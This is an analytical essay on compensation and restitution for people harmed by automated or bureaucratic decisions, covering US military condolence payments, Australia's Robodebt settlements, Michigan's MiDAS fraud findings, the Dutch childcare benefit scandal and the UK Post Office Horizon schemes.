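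The American version has these advantages only when a commander chooses to pay. InterAction objects that the rules give commanders too much discretion and too little guidance on when a payment is appropriate. There is a case for some discretion, since an officer on the spot may know that a visit from soldiers would endanger a family or that an envelope of cash would offend them. But this is a reason to let commanders decide how to respond, not whether to respond. It also doesn't explain the lack of payments in Syria. Luke Hartig, a former White House counterterrorism official, told The Intercept that troops on the ground make it easier to assess damage and deliver money, but that he didn't "totally buy" this as a reason for paying nothing elsewhere.

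The low sums are harder to judge. Hunke reports that some families refused payments because the amount seemed insulting, while others objected to anyone putting a price on their loss. Larger payments would satisfy the first group but might make things worse for the second. The Department of War says the money expresses sympathy and isn't meant as compensation. This is a coherent answer to people who object to pricing a life, but it doesn't help a family that has no income. It also makes the accompanying words more important, because a small sum with no account of what happened looks like an attempt to close the matter cheaply. Asking families what they need, as the 2023 instruction recommends where practicable, would at least show which of them want money and which want an explanation or medical care.

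Critics also object to paying people in order to win their support. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International told The Intercept, "There are not 'friendly' or 'unfriendly' civilians." A defender could reply that the money matters more than the motive, and that self-interest is why Afghans received 65 of the 71 condolence payments in 2019. This is partly right, since a moral duty that nobody acts on does little for a bereaved family. But payments that depend on self-interest end when the interest does. They largely stopped as US troops left Afghanistan, and they were rare or absent in Syria, Somalia and Yemen, where the United States fought mostly from the air. Drones and autonomous weapons let a military fight with even fewer troops on the ground, so payments made to protect troops will probably become rarer as the weapons spread.

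The fear that militants will take the money deserves more weight, because they could use it to buy weapons and cause further deaths. This fear justifies delaying a payment, paying relatives abroad, or offering treatment instead of cash, but not refusing to acknowledge the harm.

Some victims' advocates worry that condolence payments let states avoid paying reparation for unlawful attacks. Thompson and colleagues observe that such responses were supposed to add to legal reparation but are often all that victims are offered. Abolishing the payments would probably not produce more reparation, since the obstacles in international law would remain, and it would take away the little that some families get. It would do more good to make a response the default. Once an assessment finds that a strike more likely than not harmed civilians, the military should have to respond, and a commander who decides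 against payment should have to explain why in writing. Section 1213, as amended in 2021, already requires the Pentagon to give Congress its reasons for not paying, according to the U.S. Code. The Pentagon should give the families those reasons too.

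## Restitution: cancelling false debts and returning money

A welfare agency that has collected a false debt can come much closer to full restitution than an army can with a bereaved family. The agency's records show whom it took money from, how much and when, so it can cancel any unpaid balance and refund what it collected without waiting for anyone to file a claim. Nobody has to prove the agency was careless, because it owes a refund whenever it had no right to the money.

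A refund returns only the money, though. If a tenant fell behind on the rent because of a false debt and the landlord evicted them, the refund doesn't get the flat back. It can't undo an illness or a death either. In Australia, the government returned most of the money it had taken under Robodebt about a year after conceding that it had no right to it. The argument over the rest of the harm has lasted far longer. (Sums in the Australian cases are in Australian dollars.)

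### How averaging creates a false debt

A simplified benefit rule shows how large a debt Robodebt's averaging could create. Suppose a person's benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar they earn above $100 in a fortnight. Someone earns $1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 16 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. They report this truthfully and receive the full benefit, which is correct. Averaging gives a different answer:

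1. The year's earnings are 10 × $1,300 = $13,000.
2. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $500 a fortnight.
3. On earnings of $500, the benefit should have been 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $200 lower.
4. Over 16 fortnights on benefits, the supposed overpayment is 16 × $200 = $3,200.

The whole $3,200 is false. It comes from moving wages that the person earned while off benefits into fortnights when they had none.

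Suppose a neighbour did earn $500 in every fortnight of the year, and claimed the full benefit for 16 of them without reporting the wages. That neighbour does owe $3,200. But the tax office has the same figure for both people, $13,000, so payslips or similar records are needed to tell them apart, and no calculation based on that figure alone can do it.

### From the debt letter to the first refund

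Robodebt left recipients to find their own income records, and someone might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. Once the system found a gap between averaged and reported income, the recipient had to explain it or the gap became a debt, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which approved the latest settlement. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists.

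The Commonwealth (Australia's federal government) then collected the money by cutting people's later benefits, seizing their tax refunds or taking it from their bank accounts. *Government to Pay $548.5 Million in New RoboDebt Settlement* (theregisterau) reports that Felicity Button said she lost $11,500 from her account without warning while supporting a six-month-old daughter. The court found that the Commonwealth recovered a total of about $751 million from about 381,000 of the 433,000 people affected.

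When people appealed, the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions repeatedly rejected averaging, but the scheme carried on. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, a study of lawsuits over automated decisions, credit the threat of legal liability with stopping it after press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee had failed to. In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that it had no lawful basis for the debt it had raised against Deanna Amato. In the same month, the law firm Gordon Legal started a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the scheme ended.

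The government withdrew about $1.763 billion in debts and promised to refund the $751 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. It paid most of the refunds in late 2020 (Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*). Those affected had little to do but wait (Money magazine's *How to get your share of the $720 million robodebt refund*).

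In November 2020 the Commonwealth also agreed to pay $112 million to settle the class action, without admitting liability, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). The class action made two claims. One was for unjust enrichment, which means keeping money one has no right to. The other was for negligence, which would have required proof that the government owed recipients a duty of care and broke it. A government can therefore concede that a debt had no legal basis and return the money, while still denying that it owes anything for the distress.

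Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* describes how the $112 million was divided. After $10.3 million went to legal costs, people received simple interest on the money they had repaid, plus a top-up proportional to that interest. About 44% of recipients got $100 or less, and only 5.2% got more than $1,000.

These sums were small because interest compensates people only for the time they went without their money. If the person in the example had paid the false $3,200 and waited two years for the refund, interest at, say, 4% would come to $256. Someone who lost their home during the same wait would get the same amount.

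### Why a closed settlement reopened

A settlement is normally final, because people give up their claims in return for the money. The judge who approved this one in June 2021 had to decide whether it was a fair and reasonable compromise, given the chance of winning more at trial. The applicants had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but their lawyers didn't have many of the documents that might have proved it.

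Those documents came out through the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that ran from August 2022 to July 2023. The commission found that in late 2014 the social services department's own lawyers had doubted whether averaging complied with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would need to change. By 3 March the proposal drafted for Cabinet didn't mention averaging or any legal risk, and it falsely stated that income would be assessed the same way as before. The commission concluded that the minister responsible, Scott Morrison, had failed to ask why the advice had apparently reversed and had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the criticism. The commission also found that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by early 2017, nearly three years before it ended.

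This evidence supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. Claimants must show that a public officer's invalid act caused harm. They must also show that the officer knew the act was unlawful and likely to harm people, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was; carelessness isn't enough. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 approval. They argued that no judge who had seen the documents could have found $112 million reasonable.

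No court decided whether the victims were right, because the two sides reached a deal after mediation in July 2025, shortly before a four-day hearing. The court set aside its 2021 orders with both sides' consent. This is a weaker precedent than a successful appeal, which is how SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* describes it. A defendant that refused to agree could have made the victims fight the appeal and then a trial.

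The new settlement added $475 million in compensation to the original $112 million, so the missing documents probably added a great deal to what the people harmed received. They may not explain the whole increase, because the government had also changed. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland blamed the scheme on the previous government's policies, and being able to do so may have made it easier to agree to a large payment.

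### The 2026 settlement

Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new deal on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth again admitted no liability. On top of the $475 million, it agreed to pay up to $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to run the scheme.

Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses.

| Person's situation | Fixed payment | What they must show |
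|---|---|---|
| Paid towards a debt based wholly on averaging, or paid more than a later recalculation said they owed | $1,750 | Nothing further |
| Paid nothing, or turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid | $1,000 | Some loss caused by the false debt |
| Received a letter, but the debt came from income details they supplied themselves | None, and no assessment | Not eligible |
| Was close to someone who died after receiving a false debt | None, assessment only | The debt contributed to the death, and the death to a recognised psychiatric illness of their own |

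Individual assessment can bring much more, covering financial losses that followed from the debt, up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience linked to those losses, and up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness or other personal injury. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) stated that injury claims would need support from a medical practitioner. These payments are compensation rather than restitution, and the settlement excludes the debt itself because the government had already refunded it.

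SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants. The $475 million would average $3,800 each, but deductions reduce this to about $3,500. The judge awarded $35 million to Omni Bridgeway, which had helped finance the case, and a few hundred thousand dollars went on other deductions. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that Omni Bridgeway had asked for $71.25 million and is appealing. If it wins the full amount, the average will fall to about $3,200. Any money left at the end returns to the Commonwealth, so the average also depends on how many people claim successfully.

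By late October 2026, officials had not yet confirmed that anyone had been paid. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October, gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed payments. By then, someone who received a false debt in 2016 and chose individual assessment would have waited about 12 years.

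Families of people who died have the strongest reason to say that restitution did not address the harm. Kath Madgwick's son Jarrad died by suicide in 2019, soon after receiving a debt notice. In a petition, *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, she writes that the government waived the debt after his death and then used the waiver as a reason to exclude her from the class action. By her account, the government used debt cancellation, ordinarily the first step in restitution, to argue against any further redress. The 2026 settlement was the first to include bereaved relatives, and she was one of two mothers whom Beach thanked for their courage in court.

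### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia's welfare agency by using software to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began making fraud findings in 2013. The agency took people's tax refunds and part of their wages, and Bridge Michigan reports that it added steep fines and penalties. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. The state acknowledges wrongly accusing more than 40,000 people, according to SBAM, a Michigan business association.

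Some of them sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, alleging that the agency had taken their money without notice or a chance to be heard. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015, as MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* explains. In July 2022 the court ruled that those people could seek money from the state. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024.

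Everyone who qualified and claimed was due more than 100% of what the agency had taken from them. However, only 8,205 people were eligible, and 3,206 of them filed claims. That is 39% of those eligible and at most about 8% of those wrongly accused. The 8% figure somewhat understates the restitution, because the agency had already reversed many findings and returned some money itself. But the cut-off date excluded other people who had been just as falsely accused. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, said that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced" (Michigan Attorney General (2023)).

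Restitution for a false fraud finding takes more than money. The agency also has to withdraw the accusation, correct its files, and tell anyone it passed the finding to that it was false.

### Should refunds be automatic?

The best argument for automatic refunds is that few people file claims. In Michigan, 39% did. About 34% of the class registered for the 2026 Robodebt settlement, although it was front-page news and the government had written to them. Beach thought that many of the others probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. A claims process therefore tends to exclude people who were badly placed to challenge the debt, whereas the 2020 refunds didn't require anyone to fill in a form.

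The objection about cost is strongest when an agency can't tell which debts are wrong. Australia has that problem with income apportionment, another unlawful method, which it used until December 2020. When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights and didn't show which days the person had worked, officials divided the pay between the two fortnights. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution of Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that the method may have affected around 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion. Recalculating them all would take more than 6,000 years of full-time work if each took two hours, and many of the payslips no longer exist.

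The government considered waiving or recalculating all these debts but did neither. A law that took effect on 5 December 2025 retrospectively validated the method, so the debts stand and people may still have to repay them, according to Services Australia (2026). In return, people can apply until 29 January 2027 for a payment of up to $600 per debt. TasCOSS's *Australian Government*, a guide from a Tasmanian welfare body, lists a $400 payment for a $4,000 debt and states that anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to sue.

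The retrospective law is a worrying solution because restitution depends on the agency having had no right to the money, and a parliament that can create that right afterwards can cancel the duty to refund. Cost is a fair reason not to recalculate 5.5 million debts, and waiving them all would let many people keep money they did owe. Apportionment is also less likely than Robodebt's averaging to create a large debt where none existed, because it moves real earnings between neighbouring fortnights. But the payment could at least have been automatic wherever the records showed that officials had used the method.

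For debts like Robodebt's, automatic refunds cost less than processing claims. The agency knew which debts were based on averaging and could return the money without investigating anyone's work history. By contrast, the $60 million budget for running the 2026 settlement comes to $480 for each registered claimant, nearly half of the smaller fixed payment, although individual assessments probably account for much of that budget.

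The other objection is that automatic refunds go to people who did owe money, such as the neighbour who hid $500 a fortnight. That is unfair to people who reported their wages honestly, and to taxpayers. But the agency has no more evidence against the neighbour than against the person who owes nothing. If it keeps both payments until each person disproves the debt, it repeats the reversed burden of proof that made Robodebt unjust. It should refund both with interest, then raise a new debt against the neighbour if it finds payslips to support one.

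Some people who owed money will keep it under this rule, mostly where the sum is too small to be worth pursuing. Governments already accept that loss elsewhere. In 2025 Australia raised its limit for waiving small accidental debts to $250, partly because recovering them often costs more than they are worth (The Point (2025)). The waiver doesn't cover fraud, and a refund rule could exclude it too, provided that a person, not a program, decides that there was fraud.

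A refund must also not leave people worse off in other ways. A lump sum can count as income and reduce their current benefits. In September 2026 the Australian parliament passed a law to prevent this for the new Robodebt payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Any automatic refund needs the same protection from the start.

Automatic payment works less well where an agency wrongly withheld money instead of taking it. Between December 2020 and December 2025, Australia cancelled some jobseekers' benefits too early, partly because of a fault in an IT system. How much these people lost depends on how long they would otherwise have received the benefit, and some may have found work the following week. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*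 therefore describes a process in which the department searches its own records for people who are probably eligible and invites them to apply. Invitations are due to start in October 2026. A written statement is usually enough evidence for the lost benefit, and for other losses of up to $250.

This is much better than leaving people to discover the error themselves, but anyone who misses the email or can't face another form still gets nothing. The department could instead work out a provisional sum from its records, pay it, and ask people to reply only if they think they lost more.

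## Compensation: who qualifies and how much they are paid

An agency can use its own records to refund what someone paid on a false debt. Those records won't show whether the debt led that person to lose a job or a marriage. Whoever sets up a compensation scheme therefore has to decide how much proof to ask for, and whether to pay everyone a fixed sum or assess each person's loss.

The Netherlands and Britain have had to decide who qualifies for compensation, and how much to pay them, for tens of thousands of people. Since 2020 the Dutch government has been compensating parents whom its tax office wrongly treated as benefit cheats, and proof has been its biggest problem. In Britain, the Post Office accused sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, of losing or stealing money that was missing only in its accounting software. It has been hard to decide how much to pay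 them.

### Two ways to get a claim wrong

A scheme can refuse a real victim, or it can pay someone who isn't one. Stricter proof makes the first mistake more common and the second rarer, so the right level depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose an official thinks a claim has a probability p of being genuine. Let H be the harm of refusing a real victim, and C the cost of paying anyone else. Refusing then has an expected loss of p × H, and paying has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Paying is the better choice whenever

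p > C / (C + H).

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. This threshold of one half in effect treats turning away a real victim and paying someone who isn't one as equally bad. If turning away a real victim is three times as bad, the scheme should pay whenever the probability that the claim is true is above one quarter.

Setting the threshold for payment well below a 50% chance that a claim is genuine makes sense when the payer caused the harm and claimants may have lost a home or a business to it. But combining an easy test with a large payment, as the Dutch scheme did, attracts people with weaker claims and makes the average claim less likely to be genuine.

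### What the algorithm did and what the law did

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of these parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay the full amount, sometimes over minor mistakes. Some people lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

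Software helped select some of these parents. From 2013, the tax office used a model that learned from past cases and gave applications a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but couldn't see why a score was high. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

Suppose a parent received €10,000 in benefit and had to pay €2,000 of the childcare bill herself, but had proof of paying only €1,500. Until October 2019 the tax office read the law as requiring her to repay the whole €10,000, and the highest administrative court agreed.

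The scandal was only partly an autonomous system error, because the law probably did more of the damage than the model. The law would have ruined the parent who was €500 short even if the model had been perfectly accurate. Under a milder law, a biased model would still have led to unfair and intrusive checks, but seldom to bankruptcy. The first 287 parents whom an official committee recognised as victims had come under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency, not because of the model's score.

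Parents qualify for the Dutch scheme based on how the tax office treated them, for example if it stopped their benefit without considering the individual case or refused it over a trivial irregularity. They don't have to prove that a risk score singled them out, which few could do. Other schemes for machine errors could use the same approach, because harmed people usually know how an agency treated them but rarely know what its software did.

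### €30,000 after a light check

Dutch ministers repeatedly widened the compensation scheme and underestimated how many people would apply. Most of this history comes from *Minder beloven, meer doen* ("Promise less, do more"), an urgent review that the government commissioned (van Dam, Dortmans and Sibma, 2025).

| Date | What happened | Number of parents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | A committee recognised the victims of one fraud investigation | 287 |
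| 12 March 2020 | The committee proposed paying parents who had wrongly had to repay €10,000 or more | About 1,800 expected |
| 13 March 2020 | The cabinet lowered the limit to €1,500 | About 20,000 expected |
| December 2020 | The cabinet promised €30,000 after a light check | Nearly 50,000 had applied a year later |
| December 2023 | Applications closed | Nearly 70,000 had applied |
| December 2025 | Almost all assessments were complete | 43,753 recognised as victims |

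The light check was a quick search for signs that the tax office had mishandled a parent's benefit. Anyone who passed it received €30,000. A caseworker then went through each year in more detail and listened to the parent's account.

The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), sets out the formula for this second stage. Suppose the tax office wrongly reclaimed €8,000 from a mother, and she waited ten years for the assessment. She gets back the €8,000, plus 25% of it (€2,000) for material loss and €500 for each half-year the problem lasted (€10,000). The total is €20,000 before interest and costs, so the scheme raises it to the minimum of €30,000. If the assessment finds that a parent who passed the light check was not a victim, the parent keeps the money.

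About 61% of recognised parents received the minimum at this stage, and the average payment was about €40,400. Van Dam and colleagues concluded that the government had been generous to people with small losses but not to those with the largest. People who had lost more had to produce too much evidence and go through too many checks, and some of the amounts were too low.

By the end of 2024, the ministry's caseworkers had recognised 10,984 parents who had failed the light check and rejected 545 who had passed it. On these figures, the check was wrongly strict about 20 times as often as it was wrongly lenient. However, the caseworkers relied heavily on parents' own accounts, so their decisions aren't an independent test of the light check.

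### Did the ministry pay 20,000 parents by mistake?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, nearly half of all those it had recognised as victims. NRC based this on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Each parent received at least €30,000, so the total would be at least €600 million.

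The dispute is about letters the tax office sent to parents asking for information when a childcare provider's annual statement was missing or differed significantly from the parent's application. Palmen (2026), the state secretary responsible for the scheme, told parliament that the office had sent an average of about 193,000 such letters a year, and 61,000 reminders. About 87% of parents replied, so roughly 25,000 a year apparently didn't.

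Stopping a parent's benefit was unjust if the parent never received a letter, because they had no chance to respond. The compensation staff had no copies of many of the older letters, so they accepted parents' statements that none had arrived. Some officials warned that so many letters couldn't have gone missing. In the summer of 2024 the ministry received a specific tip that a record of letters and replies existed. Government auditors later found the record consistent and the mailing process well controlled.

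NRC's sources say successive state secretaries knew of the record and blocked its use. Palmen gives a milder account, saying that the organisation had received earlier warnings but kept to its policy of believing parents because it had no firm evidence of a reliable record.

The ministry first replied that nobody could say how many parents it had wrongly compensated without reassessing every file. It went further in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, which calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. The record shows that a standard letter went out, but not everything that happened in a parent's case. Some parents, for example, handed in their papers at a tax office counter, where staff didn't always register them properly. A missing letter was also only one of several circumstances that could qualify someone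 as a victim, and caseworkers didn't record which of them had decided a case.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to use the record to identify individual parents, but a weaker one to the question of how many were wrongly paid. A random sample of 400 files would give the share of wrongly paid parents to within about five percentage points, and the ministry could promise in advance that nobody in the sample would lose money. Palmen also told parliament that large-scale loss of parents' replies was implausible, which supports the officials who gave the warnings. NRC's figure could be far off because it rests on insiders' estimates, but the ministry hasn't offered a lower one.

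The ministry won't reclaim the compensation it wrongly paid to parents or calculate the total, and those parents can still claim for further losses, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Those further claims can be large. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reported that, in a court's view, a family that had received almost €700,000 was not a victim "with today's knowledge". A mistake at the first stage can therefore lead to larger mistaken payments at the next, though one case doesn't show how common this is.

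### The case for believing claimants

The tax office sent the letters, so it was responsible for keeping copies. If the parent had to prove that no letter came, the office would benefit from its own poor filing. It is also nearly impossible to prove that a letter never arrived, especially ten years later.

Another argument is that officials had ruined families over missing paperwork, so a scheme that turned people away for the same reason would have repeated the injury. Van Dam and colleagues found that this did happen to parents with larger claims, who faced constant requests for receipts.

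The threshold from earlier also partly supports the policy. By NRC's figures, about 54% of recognised parents were real victims. If nobody could tell them apart from the others, paying everyone was better than refusing everyone, even for someone who thinks paying a non-victim is as bad as refusing a victim.

But this argument depends on officials being unable to tell them apart. If the record showed a letter, a reminder and no reply, a parent's claim that nothing had arrived was much less likely to be true. The ministry could have shown the parent this record and heard the answer before deciding. Doing this from the summer of 2024 would have made little difference, because the ministry had recognised most of the parents by then, but following up the earlier warnings could have changed a great deal.

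Wrong payments also hurt real victims by taking up caseworkers' time and leaving people who suffered badly under suspicion of being among the 20,000. Even so, the ministry is right not to reclaim the money. It promised parents that they could keep it, many will have spent it, and new repayment demands based on incomplete records would closely resemble the original scandal.

The ministry's present rule is harder to defend. The ministry uses the record when a parent objects to a decision or goes to court, but not to review the cases of parents who accepted the decision. Parents who challenge an assessment therefore face a stricter test than parents who don't.

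### Why assessing every loss took so long

The first €30,000 covered most parents' losses, but not those of parents who had lost a business or a house. By the start of 2025, these parents could seek further compensation through five routes, which used three different lists of what counted as a loss. One route was a committee that calculated actual losses from evidence. Another was a foundation, SGH, where a "listening writer" took down the parent's story and staff then applied fixed amounts to the events in it.

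Van Dam and colleagues expected up to 26,000 parents to apply. The three main routes together were completing about 130 files a month. At that rate, the roughly 24,000 outstanding files would take 185 months, or more than 15 years. They warned that the work could take 15 to 20 years, allowing for objections and for delays in finding documents, which were scattered over more than 20 computer systems.

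They blamed this partly on the government's impossible promise that its scheme would be fast, careful and tailored to each person. Assessing each person's case carefully takes years, and doing it quickly leaves no time to establish the loss or compare it with other people's. A scheme can be fast and careful only if it sorts people into broad categories, and some of them will then feel that nobody looked at their situation.

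Penalties for lateness didn't help. Dutch law lets people claim money from an agency that misses a deadline, and the government budgeted €115 million for such payments for 2024 and 2025 together. Handling these claims took staff away from the files, so the committee recommended abolishing the penalties. In June 2026 the highest administrative court found that they no longer worked as an incentive.

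The government has since moved towards broad categories. Parents can tell their story to SGH or fill in an online form called MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), and the same fixed amounts apply either way. People whose losses don't fit the categories can still have them calculated individually. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), an earlier letter dated 12 February, explains that the change was necessary because about 9,000 parents were waiting for the committee on actual losses, which could handle about 900 a year.

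The same letter warns that the individual calculation will probably pay many parents less than the fixed amounts would, even though assessment is supposed to find losses that a fixed sum misses. The reason is that the two routes have different standards of proof, as fixed sums and assessments often do. If a parent's relationship broke down while the tax office was pursuing her, the fixed-amount route largely presumes that the pursuit caused the breakdown. In the individual calculation she has to make that connection plausible herself, and if she fails she can't go back to the fixed amount.

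The cabinet still aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, although the committee had advised it to drop that promise. It may well miss the date. SGH was closing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 but needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The online form can produce an offer in one month, while SGH takes three, yet four out of five parents choose SGH. Some may distrust a form run by the ministry that harmed them, and others may want to tell somebody what happened to them.

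### The Horizon schemes

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software made it look as if money was missing, and the Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. This counts as an autonomous system error because the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters had little means of finding such evidence.

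The schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 people by 31 July 2026, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). By late October, the total was above £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026).

| Scheme | Who it is for | Who runs it | Claims settled | Paid |
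|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People with unexplained shortfalls who had no conviction and hadn't joined the group lawsuit | Post Office | 12,260 of 14,609 | £1,026 million |
| Shortfall Scheme Appeals | People dissatisfied with the outcome of the Shortfall Scheme | Government department | 26 of 120 | £17 million |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | The 492 people without convictions among the 555 who sued the Post Office | Government department | 457 of 486 | £235 million |
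| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | Mainly people whose convictions Parliament quashed in 2024 | Government department | 505 of 535 | £319 million |
| Overturned Convictions scheme | People whose convictions the courts overturned | Post Office, until it closed in June 2025 | 71 of 111; the rest moved to the scheme above | £68 million |

A separate scheme, opened in October 2025, covers Capture, accounting software that some branches used before Horizon.

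The 555 claimants who sued the Post Office settled in 2019 for £57.75 million, but most of the money went to their lawyers and the firm that financed the case. The Group Litigation Order scheme exists mainly to compensate the claimants properly.

### What a fixed sum buys

Sub-postmasters who had shortfalls but no conviction can take a fixed £75,000. They must show that there were shortfalls, but they don't have to prove what the shortfalls led to. People with quashed convictions can take a fixed £600,000. Anyone who thinks they lost more can ask for an assessment instead, much as most claimants can in Robodebt's 2026 settlement.

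The government has promised "full and fair" redress. In July 2025 the public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, recommended that ministers explain publicly what this means, and the government agreed. The standard is essentially the one a civil court would use, with claimants given the benefit of the doubt. The aim is to put people, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in if the Post Office had never accused them.

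No fixed sum can do that for everyone. Imagine four sub-postmasters who lost £5,000, £20,000, £60,000 and £215,000, a total of £300,000.

- If the scheme assesses everyone accurately, it pays £300,000 but has to investigate four claims.
- If it pays everyone £75,000, it also spends £300,000 and investigates nothing, but the fourth person is £140,000 short.
- If it lets people choose, the first three take £75,000 and the fourth asks for an assessment. The scheme pays £440,000 and investigates one claim.

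Paying the fixed sum costs £140,000 more than paying each person's exact loss would, and the extra money goes to people with small losses. But it also avoids the cost of assessing three claims. By the end of June 2026, legal and expert fees in the Group Litigation Order scheme came to £30.3 million, about £62,000 per claim. At that price, avoiding three assessments would save £186,000. The real saving would be lower, since small claims should be cheaper to assess than average, but the fixed sum also spares three people a long dispute about their lives.

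The fixed sum is also faster. More than 9,300 people in the Shortfall Scheme have taken it, about three quarters of those who have settled. The Post Office also paid about £120 million in top-ups to people who had settled earlier for less. Without the top-ups, people who claimed promptly would have been worse off than people who waited.

Some people may settle for too little by taking £75,000 because they need the money now or don't know what their claim is worth. In the Group Litigation Order scheme, 158 people took the fixed sum, about a third of those who settled. Subtracting their payments from the total leaves about £223 million for everyone else, an average of around £700,000 each. These people had probably suffered worse than most claimants in the Shortfall Scheme, so the comparison is rough. But a sub-postmaster who lost a business could easily have a claim worth several times £75,000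 without realising it.

### Lawyers and appeals

Whether people realise which losses they can claim for depends largely on whether they have a lawyer. In the schemes that the department runs, the government pays claimants' reasonable legal costs from a published tariff, and firms that work under the tariff have agreed to take nothing out of the compensation. In the Shortfall Scheme, claimants can get funding for legal advice only after they receive an offer. By then they have described their losses without help, and may have left out some that a lawyer would have spotted.

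The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) gives each cost as a percentage of the redress paid.

| Scheme | Legal costs of running the scheme | Claimants' lawyers and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | £90.6 million (9%) | £8.1 million (1%) |
| Shortfall Scheme Appeals | £3.9 million (28%) | £5.1 million (37%) |
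| Group Litigation Order scheme | £11.2 million (5%) | £19.1 million (8%) |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | £1.7 million (1%) | £16.7 million (5%) |
| Overturned Convictions scheme | £17.6 million (26%) | £6.9 million (10%) |

The Shortfall Scheme spent £11 on running its legal side for every £1 it spent on advice for claimants. In the Group Litigation Order scheme, claimants' advisers received more than the scheme's own lawyers. The appeals percentages are high mainly because the appeals scheme is new, so it has had set-up costs but made few payments. The department expects the percentages to fall.

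The appeals scheme opened in April 2025 to correct poor outcomes in the Shortfall Scheme. By the end of July 2026, 572 people had registered, but only 120 had submitted a complete claim. The department aims to make 90% of first offers within 40 working days of a complete claim, and had done so for 88%. Most of the waiting therefore seems to happen before a claim is complete, while people and their lawyers gather evidence, and that time isn't included in the target.

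Of the 117 appellants with a recorded history, 105 had never settled their original claim, and only 12 had accepted an offer and later come back. Perhaps most people who accepted were satisfied, but some may not know they can appeal or may be too tired to start again. If people have to request an appeal, many of those who most needed a lawyer the first time will not do so.

### Who should run the scheme

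An organisation that harmed people holds the records and can start compensating them quickly. The Post Office opened the Shortfall Scheme in May 2020, nearly three years before the department opened its first scheme. But such an organisation is also judging claims against itself, often with advice from lawyers who usually work to keep payments down. Hyde (2026) argues in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that the process has been slow and adversarial, and attributes this more to the Post Office's approach than to its lawyers.

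Of the two conviction schemes, the Post Office's spent £17.6 million on legal administration for 111 claimants, about £159,000 each, while the department's has spent £1.7 million on about 540 people, about £3,100 each. Simpler rules probably saved more money than the change to independent management. The Post Office's scheme had to work out how to value a wrongful conviction and offered the fixed sum of £600,000 only from September 2023, whereas the department could offer it from the start. The average payment in the department's scheme is close to £600,000, which suggests that most people took the fixed sum.

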